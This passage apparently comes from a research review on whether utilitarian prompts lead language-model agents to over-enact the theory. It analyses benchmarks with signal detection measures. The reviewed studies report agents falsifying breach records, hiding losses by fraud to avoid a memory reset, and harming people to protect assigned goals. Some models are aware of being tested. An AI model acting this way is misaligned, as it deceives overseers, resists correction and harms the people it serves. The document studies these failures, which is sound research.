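The utilitarian tendency U from process dissociation can also mislead. U is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.20 for this agent with and without the prompt. If another prompt left d' at 0.76 but moved c to 0, the rates would be about 0.65 and 0.35, and U would rise to 0.30. That prompt would have changed only the agent's readiness to harm, but the higher U would make it seem to have increased the agent's concern for outcomes.

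Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem with hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also makes them report more things that never happened. Hypnosis may improve memory, which would raise sensitivity (d'), or people may try to please the hypnotist by reporting memories they are unsure of, which would only lower the criterion (c). Similarly, if a utilitarian prompt makes an agent think harder about consequences, d' should rise. If it only signals that the experimenter expects sacrifices, c should fall and d' should not change.

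The same formulas apply to help cases, with worthwhile help counted as a hit and wasteful help as a false alarm. If the prompted agent in the example also helped in 30 percent of the cases where help was worthwhile and 10 percent of those where it was wasteful, its criterion would be −0.90 for harm and 0.90 for help. These values would fit the caricature of a utilitarian who readily sacrifices others but is reluctant to give.

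### Whether models behave this way

Language models show changes in criterion without much change in sensitivity, though the evidence comes from tasks unrelated to morality. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts came from an AI. Raising the prompt's stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the other 24 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share.

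Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, study decisions about whether to act. On one set of decisions about whether to use a tool, two small models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but made different errors. The first rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the second used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

The same researchers built a test with a score much like D. A rule computes how much closer an action brings a physical situation to its goal, so a humidifier scores above zero in a very dry room and below zero in a dangerously damp one. Across the models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, answers depended on the score's sign and hardly at all on its size. No model answered yes reliably more often to an action worth +3 than to one worth +1, and the models answered yes to actions that left things no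 better about as often as to helpful ones.

Moral tests that use d' and c have the same problem, because these measures also ignore the size of D. Sacrificing 20 people to save 19 counts as one false alarm, and so does sacrificing 20 to save one. Test cases should therefore cover a wide range of D. A faithful agent's mistakes should cluster where D is near zero. Researchers can also add up the welfare that would be lost through each agent's mistakes.

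d' also can't be calculated without a correction for models that give the same answer every time, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each type. An agent that makes no mistakes then gets a d' of about 4.0 with 20 cases of each type and about 5.2 with 100, so comparisons between near-perfect agents are fair only if they faced the same number of cases. The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread in both types of case. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers.

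### Measures of exaggeration

An early measure of caricature in language models was based on wording. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) calls a simulated persona a caricature if a reader can tell its text from a default response and the text exaggerates the persona's distinctive traits at the expense of the topic. A caricature must still resemble its subject, so a complete distortion would not count.

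The measure of exaggeration uses two sets of generated reference texts, one written as an unspecified "person" on the topic and one written as the persona on no particular topic. The words that distinguish the two sets define a scale on which 0 matches the topic texts and 1 matches the persona texts, and each new text is scored on that scale. With GPT-4, general and uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. In simulated forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores.

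Applied to a utilitarian persona, the method might catch an agent that turns a question about school lunches into a discussion of trolley problems. It could not show that the agent had misapplied the theory, because a faithful utilitarian would also consider total welfare when answering that question and might score just as high. The method could also miss an agent that approves every proposed sacrifice in a measured tone.

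Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, instead compare choices by placing characters from books and scripts in simulated stories and checking, at each decision, what the same model does without the persona. In three out of four decisions, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. In the rest, the default was more cautious than the persona. A test of utilitarian prompts needs the same comparison, because an agent that approves unjustified harms without the prompt isn't over-enacting the role when it approves them with the prompt. But fidelity to a fictional character is a looser standard than fidelity to utilitarianism, which gives a definite answer once D is known.

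### Harm and benefit in ManagerBench

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying D. It puts models in charge of farms, hospitals, banks and other organisations in 2,440 scenarios. Each scenario offers one option that meets the manager's goal but does harm, and a harmless option with worse results. The scenarios cover all four combinations of a 5 or 15 percent harm and a 10 or 50 percent operational benefit. In a control set, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects and the benefit clearly outweighs it. A model that accepts worse results to protect these objects is averse to harm even when no one suffers.

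Every model became more reluctant to hurt people when the harm rose from 5 to 15 percent. The larger benefit made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more willing to do harm but had little effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. If the benefit had been a gain in welfare, a utilitarian would have responded to the size of both the harm and the benefit.

Signal detection also applies to the published scores. In the table below, a hit means the model met its goal in a way that harmed objects, and a false alarm means it met its goal in a way that harmed people. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the prompt also told the model to make sure it achieved its goal because nothing else mattered.

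| Model | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | d' with added instruction | c with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 56% | 1.78 | −1.04 | 1.43 | −2.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 44% | 1.17 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 44% | 13% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 4% | 0.60 | 1.43 | −0.03 | 1.27 |

GPT-4o distinguished people from objects better than the other three models, yet it chose to hurt people most often. This fits Simhi and colleagues' conclusion that the models recognise harm but give it too little weight. When asked directly which option was more harmful, the models broadly agreed with human raters. The added instruction lowered GPT-5's criterion and barely changed its sensitivity, much as the invented prompt did for the invented agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer distinguished people from objects and chose the goal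 in 99 percent of cases, whether people or objects would be harmed. These values are rough because the benchmark counts a refusal to choose as a wrong answer and z changes quickly near 0 and 100 percent.

None of this measures over-enactment, because the benefits are operational gains whose effect on welfare is unspecified. A farm that raises its output by half might feed thousands of hungry people or only enrich its owner, and D would be quite different in the two cases. The benchmark also doesn't test help that requires sacrifice, and models showed awareness of being tested in some responses. A welfare-based test could still adopt the benchmark's method of varying harm and benefit separately.

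### Why stated reasons can't replace choices

Checking whether an agent's stated reasons sound utilitarian can go wrong, though it would be much easier. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) show this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Some prompts asked for reasoning before the decision and others afterwards. Another model then sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight labelled consequentialist and eight deontological.

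The researchers scored the reasons from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). They also scored the choices from 0 to 1 by how often the model saved the larger group when the groups differed in size.

| Order | Reasons (−1 to +1) | Larger group saved (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then decision | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Decision first, then reasons | 0.23 | 0.64 |

When models decided before explaining their choice, their explanations sounded more consequentialist, but their decisions saved fewer people. Anyone who judged the models by their explanations would have ranked the two conditions in the wrong order. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to decide at once may rely on associations from its training and then construct a consequentialist justification.

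Some of this scheme's labels also fit utilitarianism poorly. Appeals to the equal value of every life count as deontological, although they were associated with saving the larger group and resemble the utilitarian idea of counting everyone equally. Rewarding people for past contributions counts as consequentialist, although past contributions matter to a utilitarian only through their effects on the future.

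Checking that an agent's reasons match its choices isn't enough to tell a faithful utilitarian from a caricature. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) reports conflicts between answer and explanation in fewer than 6 percent of cases under a utilitarian prompt, compared with 14 percent under a deontological one. But an agent that approved every harm and cited the greater good each time would have no conflicts. Reasons are still useful for finding out why an agent made a mistake, for instance whether it overlooked a side effect or noticed it and ignored it.

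### Contested values and obvious answers

Utilitarians disagree about what welfare consists of, how much animals count, and how many broken legs are as bad as a death, so assigning D an exact value can mean taking sides. Most of the standard, however, requires only the sign of D. Researchers can choose cases where D has the same sign on every serious view, such as one life against five similar lives with the side effects specified, and report the disputed cases separately. The totals used to weigh mistakes depend more on the disputed judgments, so a researcher should check whether the ranking of agents stays the same under other reasonable weights.

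If the prompt states D, the change in total welfare, an agent might pass the test by following cues. Told that a killing raises welfare by 4, it needs only to notice that the number is positive. It is better to describe the facts and let the agent work out the total. Matched pairs of dilemmas, like those used in process dissociation, help because very little changes between the two versions. In one pair described in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, smothering a crying baby saves hidden townspeople from murder in one version and only from forced labour in the other.

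Even when a famous case is presented without numbers, a model may recall the usual answer instead of weighing the case. Himmelreich treats such memorization as one of the confounds in trolley experiments. An unfamiliar story avoids this problem, and so does a familiar one changed to reverse the utilitarian answer, such as a footbridge case in which the push would save nobody.

An evaluator can measure the effect of spelling out consequences by running each case with and without them stated. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) did this on 100 dilemmas, without a utilitarian prompt, and found that models made the same decision both times in 73 to 97 percent of them, depending on the model. If a utilitarian agent had a high d' only when the prompt supplied the totals, it could apply the theory but could not be trusted to work out the consequences itself.

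### Refusal under uncertainty

A utilitarian who doubts the stated facts may rightly refuse to do a harm that the case presents as beneficial. How much doubt is needed depends on what the doubt is about. Suppose the case says that killing one person will save five, and the agent thinks this will work with probability p. The expected net number of lives saved is 5p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.2, so doubt about success alone would have to be severe to justify refusing. A smaller doubt about side effects can be enough. Even if the agent is certain that the killing would save the five, a 15 percent chance of a scandal that leads to 30 deaths lowers the expected net from 4 lives to −0.5, and the agent should refuse. A utilitarian may also refuse because it follows a rule against killing for the sake of the rule's good effects.

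Separating sensitivity from criterion helps to identify this kind of caution. An agent that approves 60 percent of justified harms and 1 percent of unjustified ones has a d' of 2.58, about the same as the faithful agent's, and a c of 1.04. The unprompted agent in the earlier example was about as reluctant, with a c of 0.90, but its d' was only 0.76. The cautious agent distinguishes harms that help from those that don't, and withholds approval in uncertain cases. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, jurors similarly require more evidence to convict when the penalty is severe.

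We can also check whether an agent's level of caution is reasonable. If the test has equally many justified and unjustified harms, an agent with a given d' and c behaves as though a wrongful harm were e^(c × d') times as bad as a wrongful refusal. For the cautious agent, this ratio is more than 14, which is reasonable if hidden side effects could plausibly make wrongful harms that much worse, but excessive if the case rules out such effects. For the agent with the utilitarian prompt in the earlier example, the ratio is about 0.5, so it behaves as though killing someone for no good reason were about half as bad as failing to make a useful sacrifice.

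A faithful utilitarian's caution should also depend on the facts. In *CORDA* (2026), all ten models diverted a trolley, killing one person to save five, in more than 90 percent of runs. Nine of them refused more than half the time to push a bystander in front of the trolley, even under instructions that ranked total utility first and explicitly required the push. A utilitarian might doubt that a body would stop a trolley, so a fair test has to make the two rescues equally certain. If the models still refuse, uncertainty doesn't explain it, and safety training becomes the more likely cause. Whatever the cause, the models failed to make sacrifices their instructions required, which is the opposite of over-enactment.

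Uncertainty is a much weaker explanation for false alarms than for refusals. If an agent doubts the stated outcome of a case in which killing one person leads to six more deaths than it prevents, that doubt gives it no obvious reason to kill. The objection therefore mostly affects what researchers can conclude from refusals, including refusals to give, since a utilitarian may doubt that a charity works. Researchers can test whether uncertainty explains a refusal by stating the same chance of success in harm cases and help cases with similar stakes. Utilitarian caution does not explain why an agent would kill for a 60 percent chance of saving five people but want near certainty before giving up part of its budget to save five others.

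## What the wording of a utilitarian prompt tells the model

Researchers have made models utilitarian in several ways, and their prompts differ in which side of the theory they mention. An agent may act like a caricature of a utilitarian, approving killings but refusing to give, because its prompt mentioned sacrifice and left out generosity.

### Four kinds of prompt

Researchers can name the theory, define it, give the model a set of questionnaire answers to treat as its own, or describe a policy that permits breaking rules. The wording in the last row of this table is invented, and the rest comes from real prompts.

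| Kind of prompt | Source | Wording | Mentions instrumental harm | Mentions impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* | "You are a person who strongly endorses" utilitarianism | No | No |
| Definition | Lee and colleagues | "the greatest aggregate well-being and the least aggregate suffering", "counted impartially" | No, but excludes duties as a primary reason | Yes, but not costs to the agent |
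| Answers to historical dilemmas | *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* | "How appropriate is it for you to throw ten people over board?" | Yes | No |
| Answers to Oxford scale items | *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* | "they should not favor the well-being of people who are especially close" | Yes, in three items | Yes, in three items |
| Policy | Invented | "Break a rule whenever this leads to a better outcome" | Yes, by implication | No |

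A bare name mentions neither side, so the model has to fill in the theory from whatever it associates with the word.

The definition, which belongs to the Benthamite persona described in the introduction, covers impartiality fairly well. It counts all affected parties and forbids the model to cite relationships as a primary reason, so the model can't easily justify favouring its friends. It doesn't mention that the agent itself might have to give something up.

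Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini play all five personas in their panel and answer two versions of each of 657 dilemmas. In 256 of the dilemmas, all five personas gave the same pair of answers. Among the 218 dilemmas they kept, the utilitarian persona disagreed with the virtue ethics persona 114 times and with the contractualist persona, which asks what everyone could reasonably accept, 84 times. These counts don't show how often the utilitarian persona approved a harm or a costly gift, so they can't settle whether the words "counted impartially" made it more generous.

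A model given a person's questionnaire answers has to infer the outlook behind them. The historical set has six dilemmas based on real events. Someone who gives the "utilitarian" answers approves of throwing ten people out of an overcrowded lifeboat, infecting an eight-year-old boy with cowpox and then smallpox to test an immunization, torturing a kidnapper to find his victim, and killing a few endangered lions to pay for a reserve. None of the dilemmas involves a costly gift to strangers, although in one about a hijacked plane the person deciding is among those likely to die. A utilitarian might well give all six answers, but so might the psychopath whom Kahane and colleagues imagine. The set includes no pointless harm, which a utilitarian would reject, so the answers don't show which of the two the model should imitate.

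A policy prompt, like the instructions in *CORDA* that required pushing someone off the footbridge, leaves the model the least to infer. Obeying such a prompt shows that the model follows instructions, but reveals little about how it interprets utilitarianism.

### Naming the theory or supplying answers

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* directly compares a bare name with a set of answers. The researchers measured the political positions of 12 models, most of them small, using the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Every model took the test once as someone who endorses utilitarianism and once as someone who rejects it, and the shift is the first position minus the second. A positive shift is a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

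| Prompt | Mean economic shift | Mean social shift | Directional consistency | Average size of a model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to six historical dilemmas | 2.35 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| Answers to six Oxford scale items | 1.05 | 4.01 | 0.79 | 4.66 |
| Name only | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 3.31 |

To calculate directional consistency, the researchers turned each model's shift into an arrow of length 1, averaged the 12 arrows and measured the length of the average. This length is 1 if all the models move in the same direction and close to 0 if their movements cancel out. Twelve arrows pointing in random directions would score about 0.26 on average, so the 0.22 for the bare name is no higher than expected by chance.

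The name moved the typical model almost as far as the historical dilemmas did (3.31 points compared with 3.67), but different models moved in different directions. For deontology and five other moral values, such as care, loyalty and respect for authority, a bare description shifted the models more consistently than the questionnaire answers did. For loyalty, for example, consistency was 0.94 with the description and 0.63 with the answers. Utilitarianism was the only exception, which suggests that the models had no shared idea of what a utilitarian thinks about politics.

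The consistent shift produced by the historical dilemmas is hard to interpret because those dilemmas are about accepting harm. They may have moved the models towards the politics of someone who tolerates harsh measures, whether or not that person is a utilitarian. An appendix repeats the test with six of the nine items from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, three about impartial beneficence and three about instrumental harm. One of the instrumental harm items endorses temporary political oppression.

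With these items the economic shift was smaller and the authoritarian shift about twice as large. The item on political oppression could explain much of this, since someone who endorses it has already taken an authoritarian position. The experiment can't show whether the beneficence items contributed anything. Running it once with only the three harm items and once with only the three beneficence items would test this.

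The size of the political shift also depended on the framing. In the main version, the prompt described the answers to the historical dilemmas as the model's own. When the prompt attributed them to another person and asked the model to predict that person's politics, the average shift rose from 3.67 to 5.37. When it asked the model to act as a political strategist appealing to a voter who had given those answers, the average shift rose to 6.08 and directional consistency rose to 0.93, so models agreed most when guessing what would appeal to a utilitarian. Experimenters who want to avoid stereotypes should be careful with prompts that ask how "a utilitarian" would act.

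Some of the association exists among people too. In a comparison of 60 people, the 30 who mostly approved of the historical sacrifices were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than the 30 who mostly did not. The models shifted by a similar amount on the social axis (1.95 points) but about three times as far on the economic axis (2.35 points). The models may exaggerate the economic association, or the difference may arise because they were given six uniform answers while real people gave mixed ones.

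### A rival theory as the control

A utilitarian prompt contains instructions both to apply a moral theory and to use utilitarianism as that theory. Comparing a model's behavior with and without the prompt measures the combined effect of these instructions.

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) use what they call the competing-target test to measure how well instructions separate utilitarian reasoning from Kantian reasoning, which judges an act by the rule it follows. They gave three small models moral dilemmas under a utilitarian instruction and under a Kantian one. Another model gave each response two scores from 0 to 1, one for utilitarian reasoning and one for Kantian reasoning. For each theory, the test takes the score under that theory's instruction and subtracts the score under the other instruction. The average of the two differences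 is 1 if the instructions separate the theories completely and 0 if they are interchangeable.

The Kantian prompt is the right control because it differs from the utilitarian prompt only in its theory. Suppose asking for any moral theory changes the utilitarian score by g, and asking for utilitarianism in particular changes it by a further s. The utilitarian prompt's effect is g + s compared with no prompt, and (g + s) − g = s compared with the Kantian prompt. This assumes that g is the same for both prompts. If the Kantian prompt has a stronger general effect, the comparison understates the effect specific to the utilitarian prompt and overstates the effect specific to the Kantian one. Averaging the two differences removes most of this error.

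Xu and Sun used the test mainly to study steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to change its behaviour. To make a utilitarian vector, Xu and Sun recorded the activations under a utilitarian instruction and a neutral one, then averaged the differences. They made the Kantian vector the same way. The table gives the results over 32 dilemmas.

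| Model | Theory named | Theory named and defined | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Prompts separated the theories well, and adding a definition to the theory's name made almost no difference. The vectors with and without the definition had nearly the same effect, and in Qwen, a third of the matched pairs produced identical responses.

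The vectors are similar because they consist mostly of a shared component, which resembles the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. Only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length lies along the direction that separates the two theories. A vector made from a non-moral paragraph of the same length left both scores unchanged, so extra text doesn't explain the shared component. The method can work for other contrasts, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone each moved responses towards their own tone.

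Naming utilitarianism without explaining it thus worked well in moral dilemmas and badly on the political test. One explanation is that the models' training data included many utilitarian analyses of dilemmas such as killing one person to save five, but utilitarianism has no standard position on much of the political questionnaire, which includes propositions about astrology and abstract art. The name may be enough only where the theory's usual answer is familiar, and utilitarian discussions of whether an AI agent should give away its computing budget must be rare.

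Xu and Sun scored the reasoning in each response, and reasoning can change while the decision stays the same. In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo chose the school's policy both with and without a Kantian instruction, but adding the instruction shifted its reasoning to universal laws and lowered its score for utilitarian reasoning from 0.83 to 0. A test of the caricature hypothesis has to apply the same control to choices. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, with the virtue ethics prompt as the control, only 5.8 percentage points of the rise in harmful runs are specific to the utilitarian prompt.

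Asking a model to think about morality can change its choices even when the prompt names no moral theory. Lee and colleagues wrote each dilemma in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if you ask, while in the other version the friend will do so unless you object. Someone who neither asks nor objects prefers doing nothing, whatever happens to the deer. Eight models chose to do nothing in both versions of 30 percent of dilemmas on average. This fell to 21 percent when the prompt made them state a general moral principle first, and to 14 percent when it told them to think step by step. The share of dilemmas in which they intervened both times rose from 6 percent to 11 and 14 percent, respectively.

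In a test where every harm requires action, a model that becomes more willing to act may seem more willing to harm, even if utilitarianism didn't cause the change. The effect also varies between models. Stating a principle first made Llama-3.1-8B much more passive, raising its share of double refusals from 49 to 90 percent.

Training a model to argue from a moral theory can also change its style in ways that aren't specific to that theory. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue about dilemmas from five assigned theories, including utilitarianism, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged best. After training, the model used words like "must" and "should" more often. Most of the stylistic features they tracked (86 percent) changed in the same direction under all five theories. Someone who read only the utilitarian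 arguments might have concluded that utilitarianism makes a model sound commanding.

### Keywords and expectations

A utilitarian prompt is an instruction, so an agent that acts on it is doing what it should. Demand characteristics, or cues about the expected answer, become a problem when the agent gives the answer the experimenter seems to expect but utilitarianism recommends a different one. For example, if the prompt contains the word "utilitarian" and the case involves a footbridge, a model may answer "push" by association. If the push would save nobody, utilitarianism doesn't recommend it, and the answer is a case of over-enactment.

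Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) left the names of theories out of their prompts in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* because, they warn, a model may match the keyword "utilitarian" with a phrase like "maximize welfare" instead of engaging with the case. They did not test this, and their results show that leaving out the name does not fully solve the problem. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect patterns linked to five ethical frameworks. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original wording, so the probes had partly learned the surface wording. A definition full of stock phrases such as "the greatest good" could act as a keyword in the same way.

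Personas that mention no moral theory can also affect a model's moral judgments. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers, asked 25 people whether the act in each was permissible, and classified the answers to each dilemma as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". They tested a version of GPT-3.5, a much older model. Without a persona, it matched the human classification in 32 percent of dilemmas. With personas such as a liberal activist, agreement ranged from 19 to 37 percent. Comparing the best and worst personas after the fact exaggerates the spread, but the variation shows why one prompt per theory is too few. A difference between a utilitarian and a Kantian prompt may be no larger than the difference between two wordings of the utilitarian one.

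An agent may also recognize that it is in a test, which is different from guessing the result the experimenter wants. This could raise the measured willingness to harm, since the agent might approve a killing because nobody will really die, or lower it, since the agent might refuse because refusing looks safe. Some researchers try to suppress test awareness with a steering vector to see how the model would behave in real use. Xu and Sun point out that such a vector may work through something test awareness shares with related dispositions, so it also needs a rival vector as a control. A rival-theory prompt helps with comparisons, since the agent is probably about as likely to recognize the test under either theory, but it can't show how either agent would behave outside a test.

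### The control prompts an experiment needs

An experiment on the caricature hypothesis should give the same model the same harm and help cases under at least six prompts. The wordings below are examples.

| Prompt | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Name without a definition | "Act as a utilitarian." | What the model associates with the word |
| Definition without the name | "Choose the option with the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally." | Whether the behaviour depends on the word |
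| Impartiality stressed | The same definition, plus "Strangers count as much as you and those close to you, even when helping them is costly." | Whether the agent neglects strangers because the prompt left them out |
| Rule version | "Follow the rules whose general acceptance would produce the greatest total welfare." | Whether the agent distinguishes rule consequentialism from act utilitarianism |
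| Rival theory | A Kantian or virtue ethics prompt of the same length and structure | The effect of asking for any moral theory |
| Neutral text | A paragraph of the same length on an unrelated subject | The effect of adding text |

A prompt with both the name and the definition would show how the two interact. Suppose an agent approves 60 percent of unjustified harms when the prompt only names utilitarianism, 20 percent when it only defines it, and 60 percent when it does both. The name would then be overriding a definition the agent can otherwise apply. If the agent approved 60 percent under the definition alone, keywords would be a less likely cause of the approvals, and the agent might be bad at adding up consequences. Researchers should test several paraphrases of each prompt so that they don't mistake an effect of one prompt's wording for an effect of the theory.

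The rival theory and the neutral text are both necessary because a Kantian prompt forbids many harms and may push the agent's harm rate below its usual level. Compared with a Kantian prompt, a utilitarian prompt could then appear to increase harm even if it hadn't changed the agent's behaviour. The neutral text provides a baseline for the agent's usual harm rate. Virtue ethics may be a better rival for harm cases because it has no rule against using people as a means, but a worse one for help cases because it praises generosity.

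The prompt that stresses impartiality suggests to the agent that it should give. An agent that gives its budget away after reading that strangers count as much as itself may only be following that suggestion. Cases where helping would be wasteful can reveal this, because an agent that gives just as readily in them is following the suggestion without weighing the welfare at stake.

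## Willingness to harm under utilitarian prompts

The main evidence that a utilitarian prompt can make an agent more harmful comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that the share of harmful runs rose from 70.3 to 98.7 percent. But the prompts contained more than a moral theory, and the harm counts as over-enactment only if it lowered total welfare.

### Sixteen simulated workplaces

Wang and colleagues had a language model write 16 scenarios, four each in coding, cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. Honest conduct could lead to the agent's shutdown or reset in half of them, and would hurt the organisation the agent serves in the rest. In one scenario, a security agent discovers the theft of 3.1 terabytes of data. Reporting it to the federal regulator would trigger penalties and endanger a $1.2 billion contract.

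On each turn the agent picks one of six tools, three compliant and three harmful. Each set has a tool for gathering information, one for preparation and one that ends the run. The security agent's compliant tools scan the records for the breach, package the evidence and send it to the regulator. The harmful ones suspend the monitoring alerts, rewrite the records and make the false version permanent. A second model simulates the environment and describes what each action does.

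The misalignment rate is the share of runs that end with the agent using the harmful final tool. A run in which the agent switches off the alarms but does not use that tool does not count towards the rate.

In the main experiment, ten models each went through every scenario 25 times without an ethical instruction, for a total of 400 runs per model. The rates ranged from 22.4 percent for GPT-5.1 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The rates by ethical instruction come from a follow-up, which an appendix indicates used only Qwen3-235B. The follow-up therefore can't show whether a utilitarian prompt would affect GPT-5.1 in the same way, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate was already too high to rise much.

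### What else the prompts asked for

| Ethical instruction | Key wording | Runs ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.3% |
| Utilitarian | "maximize overall utility and welfare" | 98.7% |
| Virtue ethics | "loyalty, reliability, and obedience" | 92.9% |
| Deontological | "strictly adhere to established rules, policies, and procedures" | 65.6% |

The utilitarian instruction defines the theory without naming it, so the word "utilitarian" can't have caused the rise. It tells the agent to seek the greatest net benefit "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement". In these scenarios the harmful tools break rules and the compliant tools follow them, so that clause favours the harmful tools before the agent weighs anyone's welfare. The instruction also leaves out utilitarianism's requirement to count everyone's welfare equally.

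The virtue ethics prompt is an odd version of virtue ethics. Aristotle's virtues include truthfulness and justice, but this prompt lists loyalty, reliability and obedience, and tells the agent to respond to the needs of whoever it serves. In the loyalty scenarios, that is close to an instruction to commit the harmful act. The prompt is therefore a poor control for the effect of mentioning a moral theory at all. Both the virtue and utilitarian prompts encourage the agent to break rules, in different ways, so the 5.8-point gap between them can't isolate the effect of utilitarianism.

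The agent's goal in all four conditions was to "unconditionally satisfy" the interests of a particular party, if necessary by "bypassing certain restrictions". This helps explain why the agent did harm in 70.3 percent of runs when given no moral theory, and in 65.6 percent even when told to follow the rules whatever the outcome. A softer goal, which didn't mention breaking rules, lowered the rate to 44.2 percent. Wang and colleagues report results for changing one factor at a time, so they give none for the utilitarian instruction combined with the softer goal.

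A utilitarian should have noticed that the goal conflicts with the ethical instruction, because maximizing overall welfare is incompatible with always putting one party's interests first. The agent nearly always sided with that party. It may have ignored the conflict or taken "net benefit" to mean benefit to that party.

### Who could have benefited

The scenarios don't state the change in total welfare, but its sign is usually easy to guess. In one, a patient has minimal knee arthritis, and medical guidelines recommend physical therapy. The harmful option is to refer the patient for a knee replacement because the clinic wants the revenue. In another, an investment agent must hide a 6.12 percent loss to avoid a reset that would wipe its memory, which is triggered by any loss above 5 percent. Wang and colleagues show a run of this scenario in which the agent commits fraud and stays in operation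 while the firm heads for default. Even if the agent's survival has some value, it seems unlikely to outweigh the losses to everyone who depends on the firm.

In one less clear finance scenario, a bank holds back a client's money because paying it out might make the bank insolvent. A utilitarian might well delay the payment if the collapse would ruin thousands of depositors. Wang and colleagues checked their labels with 199 people, who ranked the tools in four scenarios from best (1) to worst (6). The compliant tools had an average rank of 2.44 and the harmful ones 4.50. But these people ranked the tools by professional ethics and safety rather than total welfare.

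A faithful utilitarian would have refused in most of the 16 scenarios, so a rate of 98.7 percent fits over-enactment much better than a correct application of the theory. The rise from 70.3 percent is weaker evidence about the cause, because the instruction to be utilitarian also gave permission to bend the rules.

### A preliminary experiment with the opposite result

Before the follow-up, Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with the same model and scenarios but a stricter environment, which blocked the harmful tools. The follow-up environment issued warnings but let the tools work. In the preliminary experiment, the utilitarian instruction reduced the misalignment rate from 79.7 to 56.8 percent, while the deontological instruction reduced it to 71.9 percent.

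Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent weighing costs and benefits will comply when harmful acts fail, but will use the same reasoning to justify those acts when they succeed.

The rest of their data makes this reduction look much less reassuring, because the utilitarian instruction made the agent less likely to carry the harm through but hardly less likely to start. The agent used no harmful tool in 19.6 percent of runs without an ethical instruction and 21.3 percent with the utilitarian one, so it used at least one in 80.4 percent and 78.7 percent of runs, respectively. The share of runs in which it used a harmful tool but didn't finish with the harmful final one was 0.7 percent without the instruction (100 − 79.7 − 19.6) and 21.9 percent with it (100 − 56.8 − 21.3).

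The baseline is also unstable. Wang and colleagues report three harm rates for Qwen3-235B under what appear to be the same settings, with high stakes, warnings that don't block anything, the explicit goal and no ethical instruction. The rate was 86.4 percent in the main experiment, 70.3 percent in the follow-up and 90.8 percent in the preliminary experiment. The utilitarian instruction raised harm by 28.4 points relative to the follow-up baseline, but the increase would be only 7.9 points relative to the preliminary one. The instruction raises harm relative to all three baselines, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

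### Harm without a moral theory

Agents also do harm to protect a goal when nobody has mentioned morality. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) make models choose between committing a harm and losing a goal. They first asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, for many pairs of each. They used the answers to build a scale of importance for goals and a scale of severity for harms.

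These two scales explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe, and the two effects were additive. This resembles utilitarian weighing, except that the benefit is the survival of an assigned goal, which may not improve anyone's welfare.

A utilitarian prompt could increase harm in the same way, by making the agent's task seem more important. An agent told to produce "the greatest net benefit" may treat its assigned task as the source of that benefit. If so, a prompt that praised the task without mentioning any moral theory should have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' experiment did not include such a prompt.

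Jaipersaud and Creager also point out that a harm rate has two parts:

harm rate = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

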